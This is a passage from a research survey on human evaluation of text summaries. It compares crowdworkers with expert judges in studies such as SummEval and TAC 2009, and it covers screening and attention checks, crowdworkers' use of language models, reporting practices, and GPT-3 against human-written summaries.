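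The objection is that some disagreement is error. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) notes that when only one label can be correct, disagreement can indicate a mistake. Even Dumitrache and colleagues remove workers who constantly disagree with everyone else or always choose the same answers. This risks excluding someone with an unusual but consistent view, so they also check a sample by hand.

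Showing an assessor the same summary more than once is one way to distinguish error from a difference of opinion. If the scores are very different, a stable difference in taste can't be the reason. But an assessor can also repeat the same mistake, so consistent scores don't prove that an opinion is valid.

Another way to separate real variation from error is to ask annotators for their reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, define variation as different labels given for valid reasons, and error as labels given for invalid ones. Their annotators labeled how one sentence relates to another in meaning, explained each label, and then judged whether the labels and explanations were valid. GPT-4 was better at finding the errors than the other automatic methods, but worse than people.

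The same procedure could clarify the vote on the wedding-dress post. One labeler might recognize that summary A misdescribes one of the woman's problems but choose it because it mentions both, which is a defensible opinion about how much coverage matters. Another might choose A without noticing the false statement, an error anyone can confirm by reading the post.

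## Two experiments that compared crowdworkers with experts

Much of the doubt about crowdworkers as judges of summaries comes from two studies. In the first, Gillick and Liu tested whether crowdworkers would rank summarization systems as NIST's assessors had. In the second, SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues had crowdworkers and summarization researchers score the same 1,600 summaries. Later researchers have cited both studies as reasons to hire experts. For example, Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024) cited them in *One Prompt To Rule Them All* and recruited three students with experience in the field to judge summaries of product reviews. But the two studies found different problems, and neither shows that expertise in summarization is what makes someone a good judge.

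### Ranking eight systems

At TAC 2009, systems had to write a 100-word summary of ten news articles for each of 44 requests. One request was to describe the newsreader Peter Jennings's lung cancer and its effects. NIST's eight assessors scored the summaries from 1 to 10 for overall quality and for linguistic quality (how well they were written), with one assessor per summary. Gillick and Liu picked eight systems whose overall scores covered the full range. One of them, system F, was a lead baseline.

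Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk read the request, two of the experts' reference summaries and one system's summary, but not the articles. They gave the same two scores as the assessors, plus a third for content, which was meant to help them separate content from readability. Two workers scored each summary, and the whole evaluation cost $55.

Only workers with approval for at least 96 percent of their past tasks could take part. The researchers rejected any task that a worker finished in under 25 seconds, which removed nearly 30 percent of the work. In most of the rejected tasks, the worker had given every quality the same score, usually 10. The researchers also warned workers that they would reject scores that differed from other workers' averages.

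| System | Overall (experts) | Overall (crowd) | Linguistic (experts) | Linguistic (crowd) | Content (crowd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.16 | 7.03 | 5.64 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| B | 4.84 | 6.78 | 5.27 | 6.97 | 6.78 |
| C | 4.50 | 6.51 | 4.93 | 6.85 | 6.49 |
| D | 4.20 | 6.15 | 4.09 | 6.59 | 6.50 |
| E | 3.91 | 6.19 | 4.70 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| F (lead baseline) | 3.64 | 7.06 | 6.70 | 7.78 | 6.56 |
| G | 3.57 | 5.82 | 3.43 | 6.33 | 6.28 |
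| H | 3.20 | 5.75 | 5.23 | 6.06 | 5.62 |

The crowdworkers ranked the lead baseline first for overall quality, while the experts ranked it sixth. Its margin over system A in the crowdworkers' scores was tiny, and its score was not significantly different from those of A, B or C. The experts rated it significantly below all three. Both groups ranked it first for linguistic quality, which makes sense because it was a continuous passage from a news article, while the other systems tended to take sentences out of context.

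Without the baseline, the crowd's averages put the other seven systems in the experts' order, except that D and E swap places by a margin of 0.04. The two groups' overall averages correlate at 0.98 for these seven systems but only 0.66 for all eight. The seven differed widely in quality, which made them easier to rank than systems of similar quality would have been. The averages also don't account for which workers scored which systems, and when Gillick and Liu corrected for that, D fell behind both E and G. Still, by far the largest disagreement was about one kind of summary, fluent passages that the experts thought responded poorly to the request. Hiring more workers wouldn't fix that if they all gave too much credit for fluency.

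### Readability and content

Gillick and Liu attribute the result to crowdworkers confusing content with readability. Some of their data supports this. Across the eight systems, the crowd's average scores for overall and linguistic quality correlate at 0.95, compared with 0.14 for the experts. The experts ranked system H last overall but fourth for linguistic quality. The crowd gave it the lowest average on all three scores, so its weak content may have lowered the crowd's score for linguistic quality too.

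But the crowdworkers did notice that the baseline's content was weaker than its writing. They gave it 7.78 for writing, 6.56 for content, which ranked fourth, and 7.06 overall. They may have cared more about readability than the experts did. Gillick and Liu mention this possibility, and also suggest that readability may be easier for amateurs to recognize.

The content scores give some support to the second idea. Of the 28 pairs of systems, only 6 differed significantly in the crowd's content scores, compared with 12 in the crowd's linguistic scores. The workers apparently found it harder to tell good content from bad than good writing from bad, even though they had two reference summaries.

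### How noisy the scores were

Gillick and Liu also calculated how much of the variation in overall scores each factor could explain on its own.

| | Judges | Topics | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28% | 40% | 13% |
| Crowdworkers | 44% | 13% | 5% |

The figures for systems matter most because the evaluation is meant to detect differences between systems. These differences explained less than half as much of the variation in crowdworkers' scores as in experts' scores.

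The figures for judges are harder to compare. A model that assigns each judge a number fits better when there are more judges, even if the scores are random. With 352 random scores, one for each system on each topic, eight judges would explain about 2 percent of the variation on average, and 100 judges would explain about 28 percent. The average crowdworker scored just over five summaries, so the evaluation must have involved more than 100 people, and much of the 44 percent could be an artifact of the number of judges. For the experts, the figure for topics includes differences between judges, because one judge scored all the summaries on each topic.

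The crowd's scores were noisy. Two workers' overall scores for the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average. There is no equivalent figure for the experts because only one scored each summary, but Gillick and Liu found 226 pairs of identical summaries among the 4,576 submitted to TAC. The same assessor scored both copies, and the overall scores matched in 119 pairs, were one point apart in 92 and were two points apart in 15, for an average difference of 0.54. Assessors were slightly less consistent about linguistic quality, where the average difference was 0.63 and seven pairs were three points apart.

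The figures 0.54 and 2.4 are not directly comparable, because 0.54 measures how much one person's scores differed from their own earlier scores. Two assessors would probably have disagreed more.

### A larger comparison with the articles in view

SummEval removed several of these differences between crowdworkers and experts. Fabbri and colleagues gave both groups the same instructions and showed them the article. Sixteen models published between 2017 and 2019 each summarized 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Five crowdworkers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They saw the summaries in random order, in groups of five that always included the reference summary as a common point of comparison.

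The crowdworkers had at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97 percent approval rate, and lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. They were also paid better, at an average of $12 an hour. But the correlation between the crowdworkers' and experts' average scores for each summary was close to 0.

Random carelessness can't explain this, because the crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well. Their alpha was 0.49. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, calculated it separately for each quality. For relevance, it was at least 0.48 among the crowdworkers and 0.40 among the experts. A standard formula estimates how reliable the average of k people's scores is:

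reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

This gives 0.82 for five crowdworkers and 0.67 for three experts. If both groups judged the same thing and differed only through random error, their averages should correlate at about √(0.82 × 0.67), or 0.74.

The crowdworkers in SummEval therefore seem to have shared a standard unrelated to the experts'. In Gillick and Liu's study, by contrast, individual workers were very inconsistent, but their average scores tracked the experts' for most systems. Nobody has identified what SummEval's crowdworkers were responding to. A data error that attached their scores to the wrong summaries would produce the same pattern, and the published comparisons don't rule this out.

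### What the crowdworkers missed

Fabbri and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with three summaries of an article about a Queen's guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace while a tourist named David Meadwell was filming. The table gives the experts' average score first and the crowd's second.

| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
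| Accurate and well written | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Confused about what happened | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
| Accurate but repetitive | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |

The second summary begins with Meadwell and continues "he lost his footing", so the tourist seems to be the one who fell. It later says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency. The crowd gave it 3.4, only 0.4 less than the accurate summary, and a slightly higher score for relevance.

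The third summary gets the facts right but says that the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it full marks for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. Fabbri and colleagues say that the crowdworkers mistook the repetition for a factual problem. However, fluency was the lowest of the crowd's four scores for this summary. The crowdworkers seem to have noticed a problem with the writing and marked the summary down for everything.

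The researchers chose these examples, but the full data shows a similar pattern. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how closely each group's scores for one quality matched its scores for another. The crowd's alphas for the six pairs of qualities ranged from 0.36 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45. The experts' alphas were 0.52 for coherence and relevance and 0.43 for consistency and fluency, but the other four were slightly negative, so the mean was only 0.05.

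Haldar and colleagues conclude that the crowdworkers came close to scoring a single quality four times, which fits the halo effect. Alpha somewhat exaggerates the contrast with the experts, because it also falls when one quality gets higher scores than another, and the experts scored consistency and fluency much higher than coherence and relevance.

### What a negative alpha means

Haldar and colleagues also compared the two groups' median scores on each quality. For reference, they measured how well each expert agreed with the median of the other two, and averaged the results.

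| Quality | One expert and the other two | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | −0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The negative alphas could mean that the crowd preferred the less accurate and less fluent summaries, or only that one group gave lower scores overall. For example, if the experts gave every summary a 5 and the crowd gave every summary a 4, the groups' scores for the same summary would always differ, but two scores picked at random from the whole set would differ only about half the time. Alpha would be about −1, although neither group had preferred any summary to another.

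Something like this happened with fluency. The experts' median score was 5 for 86 percent of the summaries, while the crowd's most common score was 4 for every quality. Haldar and colleagues also tested two language models as judges, and both had negative alphas with the experts for fluency too. But the models ordered the summaries somewhat as the experts did, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30.

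*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found that nearly nine in ten human scores for consistency and fluency were 5s, and alpha tends to be low when scores vary so little. Coherence and relevance provide better evidence because the experts used more of the scale for them, but the crowd's agreement with the experts on these two was still almost zero.

Other analyses also found little relation between the groups. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared individual ratings instead of medians and found no alpha above 0.25. Son, Park and colleagues (2022), in *HaRiM+*, averaged the four qualities, plotted the crowd's scores against the experts' and saw no relation. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) found that individual experts ranked the systems for relevance much more similarly than individual crowdworkers did.

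### How the experts came to agree

SummEval's experts didn't agree well in the first round. Their alpha was 0.41, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 only after they rechecked some of their scores.

When two experts' scores differed by more than two points, the outlier had to reconsider if the other two experts were within a point of each other. Otherwise, all three had to. They could see one another's scores while deciding. Fabbri and colleagues recognized that this could pull scores toward the average and told the experts to remain critical.

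The procedure can correct slips, but it puts pressure on whoever is in the minority. Suppose two experts miss a false statement and give a summary 5 for consistency, while the third notices it and gives a 2. The third expert has to reconsider, and changing the 2 to a 5 would improve agreement but make the score less accurate.

Other projects have used stricter versions. Siledar and colleagues had their three raters discuss all scores that differed by two or more points until all three were within a point of one another, and alpha rose from 0.50 to 0.80. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports a rise from 0.70 to 0.86 with the same rule. Part of these gains is guaranteed because the rule requires raters to bring their scores closer together.

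SummEval's second round is a weak reason to trust the experts over the crowd, though Son and colleagues cite it as one, because the crowdworkers had no second round and never saw one another's scores. Even after the second round, the experts agreed less about relevance than the crowdworkers did. Fabbri and colleagues don't report how the experts' original scores correlated with the crowd's, so the revisions may have widened or narrowed the gap.

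### Skill, effort, instructions and calibration

Lack of effort probably explains part of Gillick and Liu's result. Reading two 100-word references and a 100-word summary takes over a minute at 250 words a minute, so the 25-second limit caught only the most obvious cheating. A worker who took 90 seconds per summary would have earned $2.80 an hour.

But raising the pay didn't help. Gillick and Liu had to reject more work when they offered ten cents per summary than when they offered seven, and they guessed that the lower rate attracted people who were less interested in the money. SummEval paid much more, and its crowdworkers still didn't match the experts. But it also paid by the task, so workers could still earn more per hour by rushing.

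*LongEval* (2023) describes a test in which annotators had to detect errors that the researchers had planted in summaries, so their skill could be measured without using experts' opinions as the answer key. Mechanical Turk workers were right 62 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing between two answers. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, were right 90 percent of the time. They weren't summarization researchers, so a good judge doesn't have to be one. But they may also have been more careful than the crowdworkers, and the test can't separate skill from care.

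SummEval's instructions may have misled workers who followed them literally. The definition of fluency listed capitalization errors and formatting problems as faults to look for, but the summaries were entirely in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation. Haldar and colleagues suggest that this may have lowered the fluency scores their language models gave. It may also have lowered the crowdworkers' scores, since they gave even the well-written summary of the guard's fall only 3.4 for fluency. Experts in summarization would recognize the lower case as a side effect of how summarization models process text, and ignore it. Since all the summaries had this fault, it could explain why the crowdworkers' fluency scores were lower, but not why they ranked the summaries differently.

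The crowdworkers also had less opportunity to develop a stable standard. NIST's assessors at TAC 2009 each scored more than 500 summaries on average and saw every system's summary on a topic, while Gillick and Liu's workers each scored about five on average. SummEval's groups of five made comparison easier, but the reference summary in each group was often a poor guide, and a worker who treated it as an ideal would have learned the wrong standard. The experts gave the references an average of only 3.26 for coherence, compared with 4.18 for the best model.

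Gillick and Liu recommend calibrating non-experts by having them score summaries that experts have already judged. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used such a test to select annotators, and only 167 of 787 candidates passed. Neither of the two main studies tested its crowdworkers this way, so their results come from mostly uncalibrated workers and don't show how well workers could perform with training.

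### Whether experts are the right standard

Anyone can settle a disagreement about accuracy by checking the summary against the article. The summary that said the guard was caught on a manhole cover was wrong. SummEval's experts marked it down and its crowdworkers barely did, so the experts' scores were better by this standard. As Haldar and colleagues point out, SummEval's summaries also contain more surface errors than those of current models, so the crowdworkers were missing mistakes that should have been relatively easy to find.

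Relevance depends on what the reader wants. SummEval includes a reference summary about the footballer Radamel Falcao that ends with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. The experts gave it 2.3 for relevance, and the crowdworkers gave it 4.4. The experts treated the leftover website text as a serious fault. A regular reader of online news might not notice it, and would still learn what River Plate, Falcao's former club, had said about him.

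Sometimes the experts' stricter view seems better for readers too. Another reference summary says where and when "the incident" took place and gives the American and Russian accounts of a plane's flight, but never says what happened. The experts gave it 2.0 for coherence, and the crowdworkers gave it 4.0. The crowdworkers had the article, so they may have filled in the missing event without noticing, which someone with only the summary couldn't do.

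The right judgment also depends on the task. NIST's assessors gave their lead baseline a low overall score when the task was to respond to a specific request using ten articles. SummEval's experts gave the first three sentences of a single news article 4.14 for relevance, close to the best model's 4.27. News articles usually open with the main points, so their first sentences can work well as a general summary. Someone who wants to know about Peter Jennings's illness has good reason to reject a fluent passage that barely mentions it, but a casual reader might enjoy the passage.

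Three researchers are a small sample, and people who build summarization systems may share habits that ordinary readers don't. On relevance, SummEval's experts had an alpha of only about 0.4 even after revising their scores, so their scores are hardly a single standard for judging the crowdworkers. Haldar and Hockenmaier ask whether scoring summaries for qualities like coherence and consistency is a well-defined task. If it isn't, some of the disagreement between crowdworkers and experts comes from the questions they were asked.

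Gillick and Liu also suggest having people use the summaries to answer questions about the source articles. This measures what readers learn, so the result doesn't depend on the taste of crowdworkers or experts. But someone still has to decide which questions matter, as the writers of reference summaries decide which content matters for a pyramid.

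## Screening and training crowdworkers

Crowdworkers vary widely in skill and care, so researchers try to select good workers before the task starts and limit the effect of bad work afterward. They can filter workers by platform record, test them, show them worked examples, hide checks in the task, collect several judgments of each summary, and remove suspicious answers, but each of these steps misses some mistakes.

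### Platform filters

Platforms let researchers restrict a task to workers who live in certain countries or have a high approval rate, meaning that earlier employers rarely rejected their work. But that work may have been unrelated, such as labeling photos, so a high approval rate is weak evidence that someone can judge a summary.

The Mechanical Turk workers in *LongEval* all had the platform's "Master" qualification and an approval rate of at least 90 percent, but they did little better than guessing on the planted errors. Their kappa was 0.15, compared with 0.71 for the more accurate freelancers.

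Tang and colleagues used stricter filters to recruit 350 workers to judge factual consistency. Workers needed at least 500 approved tasks, a 98 percent approval rate and an address in an English-speaking country, and the pay worked out at $15 an hour. Their alpha for 5-point ratings of CNN and Daily Mail summaries was still only 0.04, partly because they rated most of the summaries 4 or 5. Individual workers were also inconsistent. When some of them repeated their ratings a week later, their scores changed by an average of 0.92 points, compared with the 1.6 points by which two random scores from 1 to 5 would differ on average.

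Workers agreed more when best-worst scaling replaced the rating scale, even without extra screening. Alpha was 0.16 with best-worst scaling, and 0.29 when workers also scored how far apart the best and worst summaries were. The rating scale evidently caused some of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues didn't compare the workers with experts, however, so it is unclear whether the workers also became more accurate.

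### Tests with known answers

A qualification test measures the relevant skill more directly. For their study of German forum summaries, Iskender and colleagues asked candidates to rate four summaries from 1 to 5. Linguists had already judged two of them very good and two very bad. A candidate earned 4 points for matching the linguists' score and one fewer for each point of difference. Passing required 10 of the 16 possible points, and 98 of 150 candidates passed.

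Someone who gives all four summaries the same score gets 8 points and fails. But someone who gives the very good summaries a 4 and the very bad ones a 3 gets exactly 10 and passes, so the test requires only a slight ability to tell excellent summaries from terrible ones. About 30 percent of people who answer at random also pass.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, gave workers on Mechanical Turk a much harder test. Candidates read three articles and answered six yes-or-no questions about a summary of each, such as whether it was grammatical and whether everything in it came from the article. To pass, they could make at most one mistake in the 18 answers. Only 26 of the 200 candidates passed. Someone guessing at random would pass about once in 14,000 attempts.

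The answer key was the researchers' own ratings, including their opinions on whether each summary captured the most important information. A careful worker with different but defensible opinions would fail, so a test like this also selects people who think like the researchers.

*LongEval* avoids this problem by planting errors. It altered half of the test's statements, for example by negating them or swapping names, and checked that the source no longer supported them. Six of nine freelancers reached the 85 percent pass mark. But such a test only measures how well people detect false statements, not how well they judge what is important. A swapped name may also be easier to spot than a subtle exaggeration.

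Testing can quickly shrink the pool of workers, even when the test is easy. Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020), in *Towards a Reliable and Robust Methodology for Crowd-Based Subjective Quality Assessment*, started with 1,569 workers who had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on the platform's German test. Over a week, 82 of them took the qualification test and 67 passed. Of those, 46 returned when the main task opened two weeks later.

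### Examples, warnings and feedback

Some workers fail because they misunderstand the task. Examples can correct this, though they don't stop workers from rushing. Zhang and colleagues showed candidates good and bad examples of each quality, then had them explain the instructions in their own words. *LongEval*'s guidelines included examples with reasons, such as a summary that is wrong because it reverses who knocked down whom in a story.

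Warnings don't always work either. Iskender and colleagues told candidates that the summaries might sound slightly unnatural. Crowdworkers still complained that summaries made by a program were "unnatural" and "robotic", and scored them significantly lower than the experts did on five of nine questions. But they ranked the summaries similarly to the experts. Their complaint may also have been fair, since customers reading the summaries would probably notice the same thing.

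Individual feedback can correct a particular person's mistakes, and OpenAI made it part of its labelers' training. But it is slow, and few researchers would spend weeks training crowdworkers who might stay for an hour. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu et al., 2026) describes training three students to extract information from research papers. After three weeks of training, which included one-on-one discussions of their disagreements with the lead researchers, the students reached 73 percent agreement.

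### Attention checks and time limits

An attention check is a hidden question that anyone who reads the task will get right. Zhang and colleagues put theirs in the last document of the test, where a highlighted instruction told workers to ignore the task and select particular answers. Although every candidate had over 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent, 62 of the 200 failed the check. Excluding them raised the average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41.

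| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake in the test | 26 |
| Finished a further hour of work | 12 |

The main reason for failing was making too many mistakes in the test, not inattention. Of the 138 people who passed the attention check, 112 failed this way. An attention check doesn't catch people who read the summaries but judge them badly.

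Workers can meet a minimum working time and still skip much of the source. In *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization* (2020), Iskender, Polzehl and Möller discarded any task that a worker finished in under 90 seconds, but the source forum posts averaged 555 words, which take over two minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

### Workers who agree but are not accurate

Zhang and colleagues then gave their 26 successful candidates a longer job, scoring 40 summaries from 1 to 10 for how well they captured the important information. Seven never started it and another seven gave up partway. The job paid $7.50 an hour, so some may have left because of the pay rather than a lack of stamina.

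The job's length also had a statistical purpose. The researchers found that workers had to score at least 32 summaries before their agreement was distinguishable from chance. A worker who seems reliable on three or four summaries may just have been lucky.

Agreement among the 12 workers who finished had an alpha of 0.40. The closest pair of workers had a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.27 for the closest pair among three researchers doing the same task. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the workers agreed with one another better than the experts did. But 12 workers form 66 pairs and three researchers form only three, so the workers had far more chances to produce a pair with high agreement.

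The workers agreed closely with one another, but Zhang and colleagues compared some of the workers' judgments with experts' and found a worse match than they had hoped. They concluded that the workers needed more training in correctness. Recruiting the workers had cost $514, or about $43 each.

### Several judgments of each summary

Collecting more judgments reduces the effect of random mistakes. In *Best Practices*, Iskender and colleagues compared different ways of combining their 24 crowdworkers' ratings of each summary. The table shows the rank correlations between the combined ratings and the average ratings of the two linguistics students, who served as the experts.

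| Quality | Average of 24 ratings | Most common rating |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and coherence | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Referential clarity | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Overall quality | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Grammaticality | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Usefulness of the summary | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Focus | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Informativeness | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Non-redundancy | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Usefulness of the forum posts | 0.46 | not significant |

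Averaging did better on every question because taking the most common rating discards the other workers' ratings. Suppose 13 workers give a summary a 4 and the other 11 give it a 5. The most common rating is 4, and it would still be 4 if those 11 workers had given it a 1, but the average would fall from 4.5 to 2.6.

Iskender and colleagues found that using more workers improved the match with the experts, but extra ratings stopped being worth their cost after five to eight workers, depending on the question.

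Collecting repeated judgments helps less when each worker is often wrong. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, had three Mechanical Turk workers vote on summaries about novels. The majority matched experts 86.8 percent of the time on whether a summary contained a particular fact. Agreement was only 67.8 percent on a task that requires much more reading, judging whether a passage of about 4,000 tokens supported a sentence in the summary.

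If the workers' mistakes were independent, each worker would have been right about 62 percent of the time on the second task. A majority vote would then need about 27 workers to be right 90 percent of the time. Even 27 might not be enough if the same sentence misled them all.

This also limits how useful it is to remove outliers, usually workers who often disagree with the others. Removing outliers catches people who answer at random and slip past the earlier checks. One of Zhang and colleagues' final 12 workers, for instance, had much lower agreement than the rest. But when the majority is wrong about a third of the time, as it was in Deng and colleagues' harder task, some of the people who disagree with it are right. Removing them raises agreement among the remaining workers but may make the answers worse.

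### When crowdworkers come close to experts

Iskender and colleagues found much higher correlations between crowdworker and expert ratings than SummEval, which found correlations close to zero. They conclude that crowdworkers can replace experts for judging structure and coherence, and can be used with some caution for most other qualities, but that experts are still needed to judge non-redundancy and the usefulness of the forum posts.

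Crowdworkers matched experts more closely when the source posts were short and easy to read and when the summaries were short. The exception was informativeness, which crowdworkers judged better in long summaries. Iskender and colleagues suggest this was because long summaries contain more information.

The choice of summaries also made a high correlation easier to reach, because the researchers had selected five from each of ten quality levels, from very bad to very good, based on earlier crowdworkers' ratings. The comparison also used the ratings the experts had revised after discussion.

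The effect of the screening is unclear because the researchers didn't give the same task to unscreened crowdworkers. They gave it to 71 native German speakers in a laboratory, who took no qualification test but could ask an instructor questions. Their average ratings for overall quality correlated at 0.93 with those of the screened crowdworkers, and both groups matched the experts about equally well. The gap between these two groups and the experts may come from the experts' training or their discussions.

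Including the qualification tests, the crowdworkers cost €1,538, while the laboratory participants cost €1,065 for the same number of ratings. The crowdworkers were faster, though, taking 20 days instead of 51.

### Workers who use language models

All these checks assume that a person is answering. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first estimate of how often this is false. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarize abstracts, recorded their keystrokes, and used a program to classify the summaries as human- or machine-written. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

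More recent estimates of language model use by crowdworkers vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, all with approval rates above 98 percent. The share suspected of using a language model for at least one written answer was under 10 percent on Prolific and over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. But *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text. That figure probably overestimates language model use, since people also copy and paste for other reasons.

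None of these studies could confirm who had used a language model. Xu and Malkin inferred this mainly from copying and pasting, and they counted people who only had a model correct their grammar. Ordinary attention checks can miss these workers because language models can answer them, and programs that detect machine-written text are unreliable, especially for short answers.

Attempts to stop crowdworkers from using AI have had mixed results. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked to avoid AI appeared to use it, but so few of those who weren't asked had used it that the difference could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste reduced the use of language models but lowered the quality of the answers, possibly because workers who couldn't paste a model's answer wrote a careless one instead.

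These studies involved writing, and workers may use language models less when they only have to click on a rating. But those who do would be harder to catch, because they could paste an article and two summaries into a chatbot and click on whichever summary it rates higher, without writing anything themselves.

Tests of accuracy would not screen these workers out, and might even favor them. In Deng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, matched the experts on 91.6 percent of the fact checks, while the crowd majority got 67.8 percent of them right. A worker who copied the model's answers would look unusually skilled, and several such workers would agree closely with one another. A researcher who only wants correct fact checks might not mind, though running the model directly would be cheaper. But the copying would matter to anyone measuring people's preferences, because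 the labels would reflect a model's preferences instead. It would also undermine tests of automatic judges, since researchers could end up comparing a model with itself.

Many researchers do little about crowdworkers' use of language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of researchers who use crowdsourcing, in which only five, or 11.4 percent, used automatic detection tools. Another 13.6 percent kept the machine-written responses they found and treated them like any others. Researchers with over five years of crowdsourcing experience were more likely to have noticed language model use than those with one or two years, so beginners may be missing it.

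### What researchers report doing

Published papers seldom mention the methods described above. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long computer-generated texts, including summaries.

| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| How disagreements were resolved | about 30% |
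| Any procedure to ensure quality | 22% |
| Filtering of low-quality data | 6% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

A power analysis calculates in advance how many judgments a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Without one, researchers who find no significant difference between two systems can't tell whether the systems are equally good or the study was too small. Studies most often used three annotators, and the median number of items they judged was 170. Of the papers that explained how they resolved disagreements, 38 percent used a majority vote, the most common method, and 24 percent used averaging.

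Some researchers may have taken precautions without mentioning them. But Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a practice, however brief, so some of the procedures they counted may have been minimal.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The model's answers agreed with carefully checked human answers about as well as two people agreed with each other. The papers described how annotators were recruited for 90.4 percent of the tasks and the annotators' expertise for 86.5 percent. But they described training for only 18.7 percent and made the guidelines available for only 34.1 percent. Readers can therefore usually find out whether the annotators were crowdworkers or students, but usually not whether they were trained for the task.

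Reporting improved over the period. In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist with questions for authors about their annotation, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in reporting afterward, and the improvement then slowed. Papers that used annotators to evaluate models consistently reported less than papers that used them to build datasets, particularly about recruitment, pay, training and quality control.

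## How the protocol and the annotators change which summaries win

Since 2022, several studies have tested whether large language models summarize better than people. In 2023 the models won or drew, but in 2026 much stronger models lost. Improvements in the models can't explain this reversal. The studies also differed in what they asked the models to summarize, which human summaries they used for comparison, who judged, and how.

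### GPT-3 against older systems

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared a version of GPT-3 that could follow written instructions with BRIO and T0. BRIO was trained to imitate the reference summaries of news articles, and T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarization. The study used 100 recent articles each from CNN and the BBC, which GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen in training.

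Three crowdworkers from Prolific judged each article's three summaries, choosing the best and the worst, and could name more than one. The researchers deliberately didn't define quality, and told the workers to go by what they would like to see while browsing the web. The table shows how often a majority chose each system.

| | GPT-3 | BRIO | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, CNN | 58% | 36% | 8% |
| Worst, CNN | 9% | 24% | 67% |
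| Best, BBC | 57% | 20% | 30% |
| Worst, BBC | 15% | 56% | 29% |

GPT-3 won clearly, but the three annotators chose it unanimously for fewer than 30 percent of the articles. For more than 60 percent of the CNN articles, at least one annotator chose BRIO. Length may have helped GPT-3, whose CNN summaries averaged roughly 68 words, compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0. Annotators often complained that T0's summaries were too short.

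ROUGE gave the opposite result. On older CNN articles that came with reference summaries, GPT-3 scored 24.7, T0 28.5 and BRIO 31.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words a summary shares with its reference. GPT-3 hadn't learned to write like the references, and people seemed to prefer its summaries for that reason. However, the vote included no human-written summaries, so it showed only that people preferred GPT-3 to the other models.

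### Hiring better writers

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) included human summaries in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* and found that the standard reference summaries were poor. The references for CNN and Daily Mail articles are adapted from bullet points on the websites. Each XSum reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article. The dataset removes that sentence from the article, so the reference may contain facts that the remaining text doesn't support. Crowdworkers judged only 37 percent of the XSum references faithful.

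The researchers therefore hired six freelance writers through Upwork, choosing them for the quality of their trial summaries. The freelancers earned $4 per article to write a summary of about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Crowdworkers then rated a sample of these summaries.

| Summaries | Judged faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
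| GPT-3, trained to follow instructions | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |

GPT-3's summaries easily beat the existing references but were about level with the freelancers' summaries. Anyone who had compared the model only with the existing references would have concluded that it wrote better summaries than people do.

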